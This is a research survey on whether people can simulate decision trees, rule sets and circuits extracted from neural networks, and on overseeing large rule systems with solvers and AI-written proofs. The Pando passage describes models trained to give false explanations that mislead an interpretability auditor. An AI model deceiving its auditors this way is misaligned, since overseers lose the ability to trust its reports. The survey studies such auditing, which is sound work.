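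These figures are also illustrations, because nobody in either study read more than 10 rules. The true time could be much longer than 92 minutes. People in the later study could skip most of the extra rules, but in a lender's set of 5,000, thousands might mention income, so readers would have to examine many more of them and would get tired. The time could also be much shorter if a search function let readers skip almost everything, or if the rules were in an ordered list and readers could stop at the first one that applies.

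The number of errors is just as uncertain. A reader who judges each rule with 99.9 percent accuracy has less than a 1 percent chance of judging all 5,000 correctly. But a reader who notices one rule that applies to the case will still get the right output, even after overlooking others. Wrongly deciding that a rule applies is more dangerous, because it can happen with any rule and change the output. An estimate would need a separate rate for each kind of mistake, and the studies did not report those rates.

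### Where designers' limits come from

Researchers who develop tree-learning methods often cap the depth at between 3 and 6. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) uses a depth of 3 on the grounds that a compact tree highlights the most influential features. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also presents trees of depth 3 as small enough for a person to follow easily. It supports this by citing Lipton's essay, which reports no experiment.

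*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) calls depths of 2 to 6 reasonable and stops at six, on the grounds that a tree stays interpretable only if it is shallow enough and that earlier papers on compact trees used similar limits. For the range it cites *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022), which in turn cites the animal survey by Piltaver and colleagues as evidence that depth matters. That survey found no cut-off at six or any other depth.

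In a later paper, Upadhya and Cohen (2026), in *Literati*, test depths of 3 to 6 and cite the survey, again only for the general point that limiting depth helps. Their results also show a practical reason to keep trees shallow. In the version with the most flexible questions, their program found the best tree and proved it was the best within an hour in every run at depth 3, but in only about a quarter of runs at depth 6.

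Computer tests can also suggest a tree depth without testing readers. *DT-PBO* (2025) uses trees to learn a person's preferences from pairs of options and finds that depths of 4 to 6 are usually enough for the program to perform at its best. One of the trees was still so large that the paper shows a pruned version to make it readable.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, cap the depth at 4 because people usually examine one prediction at a time. They use the length of a path as a proxy for the effort of checking it, but state that neither path length nor the number of leaves is enough to show that people can interpret a tree. They recommend future studies with people.

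Their trees also show that a depth limit can still allow very different total sizes. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves if every question has two answers, but their trees can have up to four answers per question, which allows up to 256 leaves. They had about 21 leaves on average and 77 on one dataset, seven times as many as the largest tree in the animal survey.

The questions in a tree can also become more complex. Upadhya and Cohen designed trees in which a single question can send several separate ranges of a feature down the same branch. In one of their examples, three of the questions would each need at least three more splits in an ordinary tree. They acknowledge that such questions may take more effort to understand. A depth of 6 in their trees is therefore not equivalent to a depth of 6 in the animal survey.

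The choice of depth can affect what a study measures as well as how readable the tree is. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) examines decisions in services for homeless people, using trees of depth 4, taken from earlier work, as the baseline. It counts departures from a tree as discretion. A decision that departs from a shallow tree may agree with a deeper one, so the depth limit partly determines what counts as discretion. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis at depths 2, 3, 5 and 6. This is a sensible check on their conclusions, but it cannot show which of these trees staff could follow.

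Designers of formulas set limits in the same way. Virgolin and colleagues limited their program to formulas of at most 100 components because they considered it obvious that longer ones would not be interpretable. The formulas in their survey had at most 31 components.

### The sizes that people have tried

The table brings together the main experiments that give a size or a clear measure of difficulty.

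| Study | Model and size | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piltaver and colleagues | Trees with 3 to 11 leaves, depth 2 to 7 | Classify a case; find an unusual group | 97.6% correct; 72.8% correct |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Trees of depth 2 or 3 | Predict a network with the tree in view | 75 to 79% correct |
| Slack and colleagues | Trees, logistic regressions and networks with 2 to 5 features | Work out the output | 77%, 64% and 60% correct |
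| Tambwekar and colleagues | Trees with at most 4 levels | Predict a simulated car | Over one more of four correct than with text |
| Bastani and colleagues | Tree with 16 leaves; smaller rule list | Answer a question about one group of patients | About 91% correct; 65% correct |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Sets of 2 to 10 rules | Check a suggested output | 3.3 to 3.8 s slower per rule, probably less accurate |
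| Lage and colleagues | Sets of 2 to 10 rules | Predict, check or change an output | About 1.1 s slower per rule, no clear loss of accuracy |
| Yuan and colleagues | 18 rules, 8 features | Find the most common prediction | Close to 100% correct, faster with columns |
| Ming and colleagues | List of 20 rules | Answer questions with an interactive display | 120 of 126 answers correct |
| Ai and colleagues | Strategies of 1, 2 and 7 rules | Play a game from memory | Explanation helped with 2 rules, scores fell with 7 |
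| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Weighted sums with 2 or 8 features | Guess the model's price | Average error of $132,000 with 2, $261,000 with 8 |
| Halford and colleagues | 2 to 5 interacting variables | Complete a description of a graph | Worse with 4 than with 3, no better than chance with 5 |
| Virgolin and colleagues | Mathematical formulas with up to 4 levels | Find a value or describe behaviour | Nested operations cost far more than added variables |
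| Booth and colleagues | Logical formulas in English | Check one situation | 92.6% correct |
| Siu and colleagues | Temporal formulas with 17 to 49 symbols | Judge everything a formula allows | 45% correct, with 33% expected from guessing |
| Hurley and colleagues | Temporal formulas with 43 to 97 symbols | Judge everything a formula allows | 65% correct, with 50% expected from guessing |

Across the experiments, larger models did not consistently get worse results, because the readers and tasks differed so much. A size limit based on the scores for trees of depth 2 or 3 would rule out larger trees that people in the animal survey traced easily.

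The largest models in the table have 16 leaves, 20 rules, eight features or 97 symbols. A model with 5,000 rules is 250 times as long as the longest rule list, which is too far beyond these results for any curve fitted to them to be reliable.

An organisation that needs a limit for its own staff can measure one for a particular model and task. Suppose a lender wants clerks to trace at least 95 percent of applications correctly. A clerk who got 5 percent wrong would have less than a 5 percent chance of tracing 59 in a row correctly. A clerk who does so has therefore given good evidence of meeting the standard, provided that the lender chose the applications at random and that guessing would rarely give the right output. The result would apply only to tracing applications through that model, and the lender would need a separate test for questions about the whole policy.

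## Can people simulate circuits extracted from neural networks?

Researchers who extracted a circuit with about half a dozen main components from a neural network used it to predict mistakes that the network then made. No published experiment appears to have tested whether other people can make such predictions. Many circuits are far larger, leave out part of the computation, and cover only one task or one input.

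### How researchers extract a circuit

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that set how strongly one component affects another. Large networks have billions of them. Researchers who look for circuits assume that a small part of the network does a given task, and that it follows a simpler procedure than the network as a whole, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains. They usually work in four steps:

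1. Choose a task with a clear right answer, such as closing a quotation.
2. Find the components that matter, for example by switching each one off and measuring how much the output changes.
3. Remove the rest by fixing every other component at zero or at its average value, so that it can no longer pass on anything about the input.
4. Test whether what remains still does the task.

Researchers may also do the reverse and remove only the circuit. If the network then fails at the task, it needed those components.

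A well-known early example is the circuit for identifying indirect objects that Wang and colleagues found in 2022. A language model should complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, counts this circuit among the strongest evidence for the approach, but notes that most detailed analyses still cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests.

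### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In an ordinary language model, nearly all weights are nonzero, so almost everything affects everything else. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights had to be zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The models learned from Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, and a program searched for the smallest circuit that did each task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent (e^−0.15) for the right answer. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

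In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, a "quote detector" responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. In the same layer, a "quote type classifier" takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. In a later layer, an attention head (a component that moves information from one place in the text to another) uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the end of the text.
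4. A positive value there leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron or a channel through which components read or write values, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Once someone has worked out what the nodes do, the circuit amounts to a tree with one question, whether the opening quotation mark is double.

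Working that out takes much longer than reading a tree. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of researcher time on each of three circuits, removing unneeded nodes by hand and testing their descriptions of the remaining nodes. At that rate, all 20 tasks would take a month of working days, and probably longer, because they picked three circuits that looked simple.

### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

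Another of the three circuits decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the text so far, and closes with two brackets if the average is above a threshold. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.15. (A token is a word or a piece of one, or here a symbol.)

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output | Correct? |
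| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | One bracket | Yes |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | Two brackets | Yes |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | Two brackets | No |
| Longer list inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | One bracket | No |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Long lists misled the complete model as well as the circuit, and they also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

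This resembles forward simulation, and it is good evidence that people can learn something unexpected about a network from a circuit. But the researchers predicted a type of failure and did not report a score over many individual cases. They also knew the circuit far better than a newcomer would.

The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The diagram also leaves out 59 other components with 1,217 edges. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers hope that people could eventually read the quotation circuit without examples of its task, but think this would be difficult for the bracket circuit.

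Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. In preliminary work, the team linked a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changing a component in the sparse model also changed the ordinary model's output.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) present a method for analysing existing models. They train a second set of components, called features, to imitate the model's neurons. Features are inactive most of the time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. For a given input, the researchers draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are mainly active features and the edges show how much one node contributes to another.

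*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A shortcut also leads directly from Dallas to Austin.

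To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is a counterfactual test that changes a component instead of the input. A correct result supports that part of the graph but doesn't show that the graph is complete.

Readers see a diagram with a handful of boxes, but the graph behind it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, even after the researchers remove the less important parts. They can remove more, but doing so has drawbacks. This table is for one input, in which the model had to complete an acronym.

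| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the influence on the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. With 27 nodes, the graph is closer in size to the trees people have traced in experiments, but over 40 percent of that influence is missing.

Researchers group related features by hand to reduce such a graph to a few boxes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. They also did not measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain. Experts also grouped features by hand in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that process images and text.

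Anthropic estimates that understanding one circuit takes a few hours, even for an input of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the inputs they tried. If every attempt takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds, getting one satisfying insight takes about twelve hours on average.

### What the graphs leave out

The imitation is only partly accurate. In a small test model, the best set of features led to the same next token as the original in 50 percent of cases. (The researchers left out inputs on which the model was wrong or was at least 80 percent confident, so the match may be better on easy text.)

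For an individual graph, the researchers correct the imitation by adding "error nodes", which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The graph then gives the model's exact output, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. When the model refused one garbled request for malicious software, almost all the nodes for the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why it refused.

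The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. According to the graph, the model answers "B" because a feature marks B as the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, which is what someone checking its reasoning would want to know.

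Each graph covers a single input, much as a path through a tree covers a single applicant. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold for all inputs, but found most of them hard to understand. They had more success when they looked only at adding numbers below 100. Even for this task, 2,931 features played a prominent part in the small model, although a person can write the rules for adding two such numbers in a few lines.

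### When a readable circuit is wrong

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, produced small circuits in a different way. They trained a model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. After a passage in which hungry Jack "went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 percent. Keeping only 11 neurons preserves 95 percent of that probability, while removing those 11 preserves about 20 percent of it. Fourteen of 15 further circuits reached 95 percent with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. Each of these circuits explains only one prediction, whereas those of Gao and colleagues cover a whole task.

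*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that researchers can also trace circuits through a model's ordinary neurons, without training a set of features to imitate them.

However, a small circuit that does the task may not be the one the network uses. A replication of the OpenAI study, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, shows this with sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him" because the first name is male. The sentences for extracting the circuit always paired a male name with a female one. On such pairs, two rules give the same answer:

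- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

If the names are Leo and Peter, matching the gender of the first name gives "him", while avoiding the gender of the second gives "her". The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent on same-gender pairs, so it mostly matched the first name. The researcher extracted a circuit 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 that did well on mixed pairs. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender pairs. Someone who perfectly simulated one of those failing circuits would be wrong about the model on most same-gender sentences.

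The same method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". So an extracted circuit can perform a task accurately even if the original network never worked that way.

These results may not apply fully to OpenAI's circuits, because the replication fixed the removed components at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. Using averages may make the circuits more faithful, but it also makes them larger. The circuit for matching a pronoun to a name has around 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues consider their own test of faithfulness imperfect.

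Attribution graphs can also mislead readers about a model's intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy model with known workings, using the same type of imitation as Ameisen and colleagues. The imitation can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same outputs. A reader could then predict the output correctly but be wrong about the effect of changing an intermediate step.

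Researchers can also reach different conclusions about the same network depending on how they extract and compare its circuits. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies this in models with about 416 million parameters that choose steps in machine-checked proofs.

### Have people outside the research teams tried?

The closest experiments with outsiders used explanations other than circuits. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), participants saw explanations based on parts of an image and had to predict which kind of bird a vision model would choose, a task called forward simulation.

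In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support, then predict the chatbot's traits, such as empathy or a tendency to flatter. The researchers compared these predictions with scores calculated from the model's internal activity. People misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse.

Some participants then saw the scores in a chart, which made them trust the chatbot more. The researchers did not ask for new predictions afterwards, so it is unknown whether the chart also helped people predict the chatbot's behaviour. If it didn't, the added trust would be bad for oversight.

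The bracket circuit would suit a proper test of whether people can simulate a circuit. Researchers could show it to one group and only examples of the model's output to another, then ask both groups to predict the output for simple lists, long lists and inputs with stray brackets. Gao and colleagues have published their models and circuits, along with software for viewing them.

### Decision trees hidden in a language model

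*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether looking inside a model helps an auditor predict its decisions. The auditors were language models, not people. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to follow decision trees of depth 1 to 4, and kept only those that were over 95 percent accurate. Each tree used some of the ten facts in a case to make a decision, such as whether to buy a car.

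The auditor saw ten cases with the model's decisions and, in some conditions, one interpretability tool's output for those cases. One language model, GPT-5.1, wrote a rule from this information, and another, GPT-4.1, applied the rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the predictions matched the decisions of models that had not learned to explain themselves. Relevance patching estimates how much each fact affected a decision.

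| Depth | Leaves | Ten cases only | With circuit tracing | With relevance patching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 94.4% | 92.3% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 83.9% | 79.2% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 64.5% | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 57.2% | 57.2% | 60.8% |

Circuit tracing, based on the method of Ameisen and colleagues, did not reliably help the auditor, nor did it help the auditor identify which facts the tree used. A simple program that searched for trees consistent with the ten cases, without access to the model's internals, averaged 77.1 percent over the four depths, compared with 73.3 percent for the auditor with circuit tracing.

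When the researchers had trained a model to explain its decisions truthfully, asking it worked best, and the auditor got 81.8 percent right, compared with 73.0 percent from the cases alone. When the model had learned to give false explanations, asking it lowered the score slightly, from 75.0 to 73.1 percent.

The fall in accuracy with depth is weak evidence about how well anyone can read a tree, because the auditor never saw one. It had to infer the tree from ten cases, which are too few for the deeper trees. At depth 4, the chance that a new case ends at a leaf none of the ten cases reached is about (15/16)^10, or 52 percent. Even an auditor who knew every question in the tree would have to guess the output at those leaves, and would score only about 74 percent.

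The experiment doesn't show that circuits are useless to auditors. The tool relied on existing features for the original language model, and those features may not have matched the newly learned rules well. The auditor also couldn't choose which cases to examine, or change a component and observe the effect, as the researchers did with Texas and California. People or stronger language models might make better use of the same information. Still, circuit tracing didn't help the auditor find the hidden rules, even though they were far simpler than most of what a language model does.

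### What carries over from trees and rules

People probably have the same difficulties with circuits as with written rules. They misjudge what short formulas allow even when they can see the whole formula, and there is no reason to expect them to do better with a circuit of similar size. Their success at tracing small trees is less likely to carry over, because a circuit lacks several things that make those trees easy to trace.

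In the loan tree, "employed" means roughly the same thing to everyone, but a circuit's components have only numbers until researchers name them. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Anyone who relied on the wrong label would expect the feature to respond to 7 + 8. Features can be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers also wrote twelve inputs that the model completed with "during" and found no feature active for all of them.

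In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model describe when individual weights matter, though not what they do, and then checked the descriptions on new text. In the strictest test, about 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 10 percent in another had a description that passed, compared with at most 1.5 percent in two ordinary models.

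A circuit also works with continuous values. A clerk who knows that a debt is above 40 can forget the exact amount, but someone simulating the bracket circuit has to track the size of an average that changes with every token. A reader who simplifies the circuit to "two brackets if the list is nested" will be right about short lists but wrong about long ones. Slack and colleagues found that people were worse at running small networks by hand than at tracing decision trees, though the networks also required more operations.

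People can trace the loan policy with confidence because it is complete, but even a perfect trace of a circuit may give the wrong output if a missing component matters for that input. The wine and mushroom trees had the same weakness, but the researchers could measure their fidelity by comparing outputs. Researchers can also test a circuit this way on its own task, but the pronoun example shows that a circuit that scores well there may do worse on slightly different sentences.

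Finally, a circuit covers one narrow task, whereas the loan policy has an output for every applicant. The quotation circuit does not explain most of the code that its model can write. Someone who understood it completely still could not tell whether the model ever writes code that deletes a user's files, because they would also have to know which other circuits could affect the output, and there is no list of them to check.

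## How can people oversee rule systems too large to read?

People can have a computer search for any input that makes the system break a stated requirement, instead of reading the rules themselves. Language models now also write proofs that cover whole programs. Someone still has to state the right requirement. The problem dates back to at least the 1980s, when companies were running systems with thousands of rules.

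### XCON and its thousands of rules

XCON was an expert system, a program that applies rules based on specialists' knowledge. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to add missing parts to customers' computer orders and work out where each part went and how to connect it, so that the computers would work. According to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years, and about half of them changed every year, which works out to about twelve every working day.

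*Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) gives an average of about six conditions per rule, or about 37,000 conditions in all. A university course text, *Configuring the Computer System*, prints one rule with 14 conditions. The rule places one type of disk drive, and it applies only if no similar drive still needs a place closer to the processor. To know when the rule applies, a reader therefore has to know which drives other rules have already handled.

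XCON performed well but became hard to change. Its rules altered the customer's order as they ran, so if one rule added a power supply, another rule could then apply. Developers had to make the rules run in the right sequence, and Neumann reports that they used various tricks to do this over the years. Some rules also covered more than one situation, and a developer who wanted to change such a rule could not be sure what it was originally for.

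DEC created a new language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. Developers could group the rules for one subtask and give the group a standard procedure: propose actions, eliminate unsuitable ones, carry one out and review the result. Templates limited how developers could write rules. No one person could maintain all the product knowledge, so DEC also divided the rules into modules in which maintainers could specialise. This division helps most when a change affects only one module.

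XCON was still large after the restructuring, with 10,129 rules by September 1988, according to the course text, which draws on Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989). DEC estimated that XCON saved it around $40 million a year, which gave it good reason to keep maintaining the system.

### Do larger firewalls contain more mistakes?

A firewall controls which traffic may pass between computer networks, such as a company's own network and the internet. Administrators write its rules by hand, and companies rarely let outsiders see them. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) analysed 37 rule sets from organisations that had paid for an audit. *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) repeated the analysis with newer and more varied rule sets.

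| | 2004 study | 2010 study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule sets | 37 from Check Point firewalls | 54 from Check Point and 30 from Cisco firewalls |
| Years of collection | 2000 to 2001 | 2003 to 2005 |
| Complexity | Rules + objects + pairs of interfaces | Check Point: rules × interfaces + objects; Cisco: lines in the file − 50 |
| Kinds of error counted | 12 | 36 |
| Expected errors at a complexity of 100 | About 6 | About 6 |
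| Expected errors at a complexity of 1,000 | About 8 | About 14 |

The average firewall in the first study had 144 rules, four interfaces (connections to networks) and 968 objects (named computers or groups of computers that the rules refer to). The largest had 2,671 rules.

The errors were serious. In the first study, almost 80 percent of the firewalls had a rule that let in any kind of traffic from outside. In the second, 42 percent let in Microsoft services that many internet worms had used to spread. Firewalls running newer versions of the software had significantly fewer errors in the first study but not in the second.

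Both studies found more errors in more complex rule sets. In the first study, every firewall with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100, although two other firewalls below 100 had at least six errors. Wool concludes that complex rule sets are too difficult for administrators to manage.

But the correlation doesn't establish this. Wool counted each kind of error once per firewall, no matter how many rules caused it, so a longer rule set had more chances to contain each kind. If each rule has a 1 in 200 chance of containing a certain mistake, the chance that the mistake appears at least once is about 10 percent with 20 rules and 63 percent with 200. Large firewalls would then have more errors even if their administrators understood every rule equally well. The samples may also lean towards badly configured firewalls, and Wool co-founded the company that sells the auditing software.

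One bad firewall rule is enough to let an attacker into a network. Wool recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. Each rule set is then easier to read, but anyone checking what can reach a computer behind two firewalls has to consider both.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy every logical condition it is given. To check whether a rule system meets a requirement, people give the solver the rules and the opposite of that requirement. Any input the solver finds breaks the requirement. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the requirement holds for every input.

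Suppose the lender from the first section requires that nobody whose debt is larger than their income gets a loan. The solver then looks for an applicant who meets three conditions:

- Debt is 40 or less.
- The applicant has a guarantor, or has a job and an income above 30.
- Debt is above income.

The applicant whose case the first section traced, with a debt of 35, an income of 25 and a guarantor, meets all three. The trace was correct, but it would not have alerted a clerk to the problem.

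The lender lowers the debt limit to 30. Anyone who qualifies through a job now has an income above 30 and a debt of at most 30, so these applicants can no longer break the requirement. But the solver finds another applicant who has a guarantor, a debt of 28 and an income of 25. The lender then requires an income above 30 from people with a guarantor too. Now every borrower has a debt of at most 30 and an income above 30, which contradicts the third condition. The solver finds that no such applicant exists for any amount of debt and income.

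A solver can check a larger set of rules without trying every combination of facts. It assumes a value for one fact, works out what follows, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. It also records what caused the contradiction, so it can skip other combinations with the same flaw. Some questions still take too long, as expected from the worst-case results, and the solver may then stop without an answer, which is not evidence that the rules are safe.

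The answer also depends on how closely the solver's version of the rules matches the real ones. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) describes an attempt to analyse real firewalls with the publicly available tools, none of which could handle the rules. Most did not support the conditions that the rules used. If a tool ignores a condition, its result may be wrong for the real firewall.

### Access policies and forests of trees

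Amazon uses solvers to check who can reach its customers' data. Backes and colleagues described the method in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). An access policy contains statements that allow or deny requests, and a request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. A reader therefore cannot tell from one "allow" statement who gets access. The tool translates the whole policy into a formula and can search for a request from an outsider that would succeed. Rungta's paper on this work, from 2022, has the title *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*. (SMT solvers can handle numbers and text as well as true-or-false statements.)

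The tool can also compare two policies by searching for a request that one allows and the other doesn't. This is useful when rules change as often as XCON's did. In the loan example, a solver could look for someone who gets a loan under the new policy but not the old one. It would find nobody, because the lender only added restrictions, so a reviewer would need to consider only the people who can no longer borrow.

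Solvers can check models that nobody could read rule by rule, such as a random forest, in which many trees vote on each applicant. To find an error, the solver looks for a combination of leaves, one from each tree, that gives the wrong output and that a single applicant could reach. A forest of 100 trees with 16 leaves each has 16^100, or about 10^120, combinations. But if one leaf requires an income above 30 and another an income below 20, no applicant can reach both, so the solver can discard every combination that contains them.

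Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, studied how much an input has to change before a tree-based model's output flips. For models with hundreds of deep trees, their method calculates a size of change that is guaranteed not to flip the output, though the true limit may be higher. The method can therefore fail to confirm that a safe model is safe, but it never confirms an unsafe one.

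### Compact proofs about neural networks

Running a small neural network on every possible input would prove how accurate it is. If the network has to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 (about 17 million) inputs. With ten numbers there are over 10^18, so a proof has to cover many inputs at once.

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of several numbers, worked out how the networks did it, and used that to prove a minimum accuracy. For example, a proof might use the fact that a network gives more weight to larger numbers, instead of checking each combination of numbers separately.

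They compared 102 ways of constructing such a proof. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful account of how it worked gave a higher guaranteed accuracy. The proof has to allow for the largest errors the unexplained parts of the network could cause. Even if each part has only a small effect, these allowances add up and may make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

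As the previous section explained, an extracted circuit can perform a task well without being what the network really uses. A proof would help because it covers the complete network. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, their guarantee will be weak rather than false. But these networks were tiny, and their task was simple to define, unlike most of what a language model does.

### Proofs written by AI

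Proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, which translates the language C into machine code, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of code and proof. The same paper reports about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel has only about 8,700 lines of C, according to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026).

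Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are programs that run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned these tests into statements about *all* inputs up to a fixed size, which Claude then proved.

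EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB. A 64 MB input contains about half a billion bits, so there are around 2 to the power of half a billion possible inputs.

The proofs have about 180 million lines in total, according to the Russian-language report OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Reading all the proofs at one line per second would take almost six years without a break. The Rocq Prover program checks every step, so nobody has to read them. People still have to trust the Rocq Prover, the statement it checked, and the description of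 the processor and operating system that the proofs assume.

The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and Claude prepared fixes. One bug, in the library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

Anthropic's proofs are about 900 times as long as those for seL4, but most of them show only that a program never crashes, and such a program can still give wrong answers. The seL4 proof shows much more, that the code does exactly what its specification requires. In one case Claude proved something closer to the seL4 result, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib follows the published standard.

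A second project covers x86, the type of processor in most ordinary computers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about everything a Linux process does while running one complete program. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. Zellic and V12 produced it using AI models guided by human experts. Because the proof concerns the machine code itself, it holds even if the software that produced the code has bugs.

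Neither project dealt with a business rule system, but the sizes are comparable. If XCON's 10,129 rules still had six conditions each, they contained about 60,000 conditions, only a few times the number of instructions in one of Claude's test programs. Length alone is therefore no longer a good reason to think that nobody can check such a system. Deciding what to prove about it would be harder, because proving that the program does not crash gives little assurance that a customer gets the right computer.

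### Who checks the requirement?

A proof doesn't help the lender if the requirement is wrong, and people often misjudge what even a short formula allows. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the difficulty lies in writing the specification. They give the example of a false step in a calculation: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). A language model translated this into a formal statement in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so no case could contradict the statement, and a computer could prove it.

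The same can happen with rules. The requirement "no steady earner without a job gets a loan" holds for every possible lending policy, because a steady earner has a job by definition. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a test in which 89.5 percent of an AI agent's formal statements passed the computer's checks, but only 60.5 percent expressed the intended meaning. On those figures, about a third of the statements that passed failed to express it.

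One reply is to keep requirements short. The lender's requirement about debt and income fits on one line, however many rules the policy has. People can often split a long requirement and have a solver check each part separately, because "A and B must always hold" means that A must always hold and B must always hold. Anthropic's project used essentially the same requirement for all 239 programs, so people had to get it right only once. But short requirements can leave gaps. A policy that refuses everyone will pass if nobody thinks to require that employed people with high incomes and low debts get loans.

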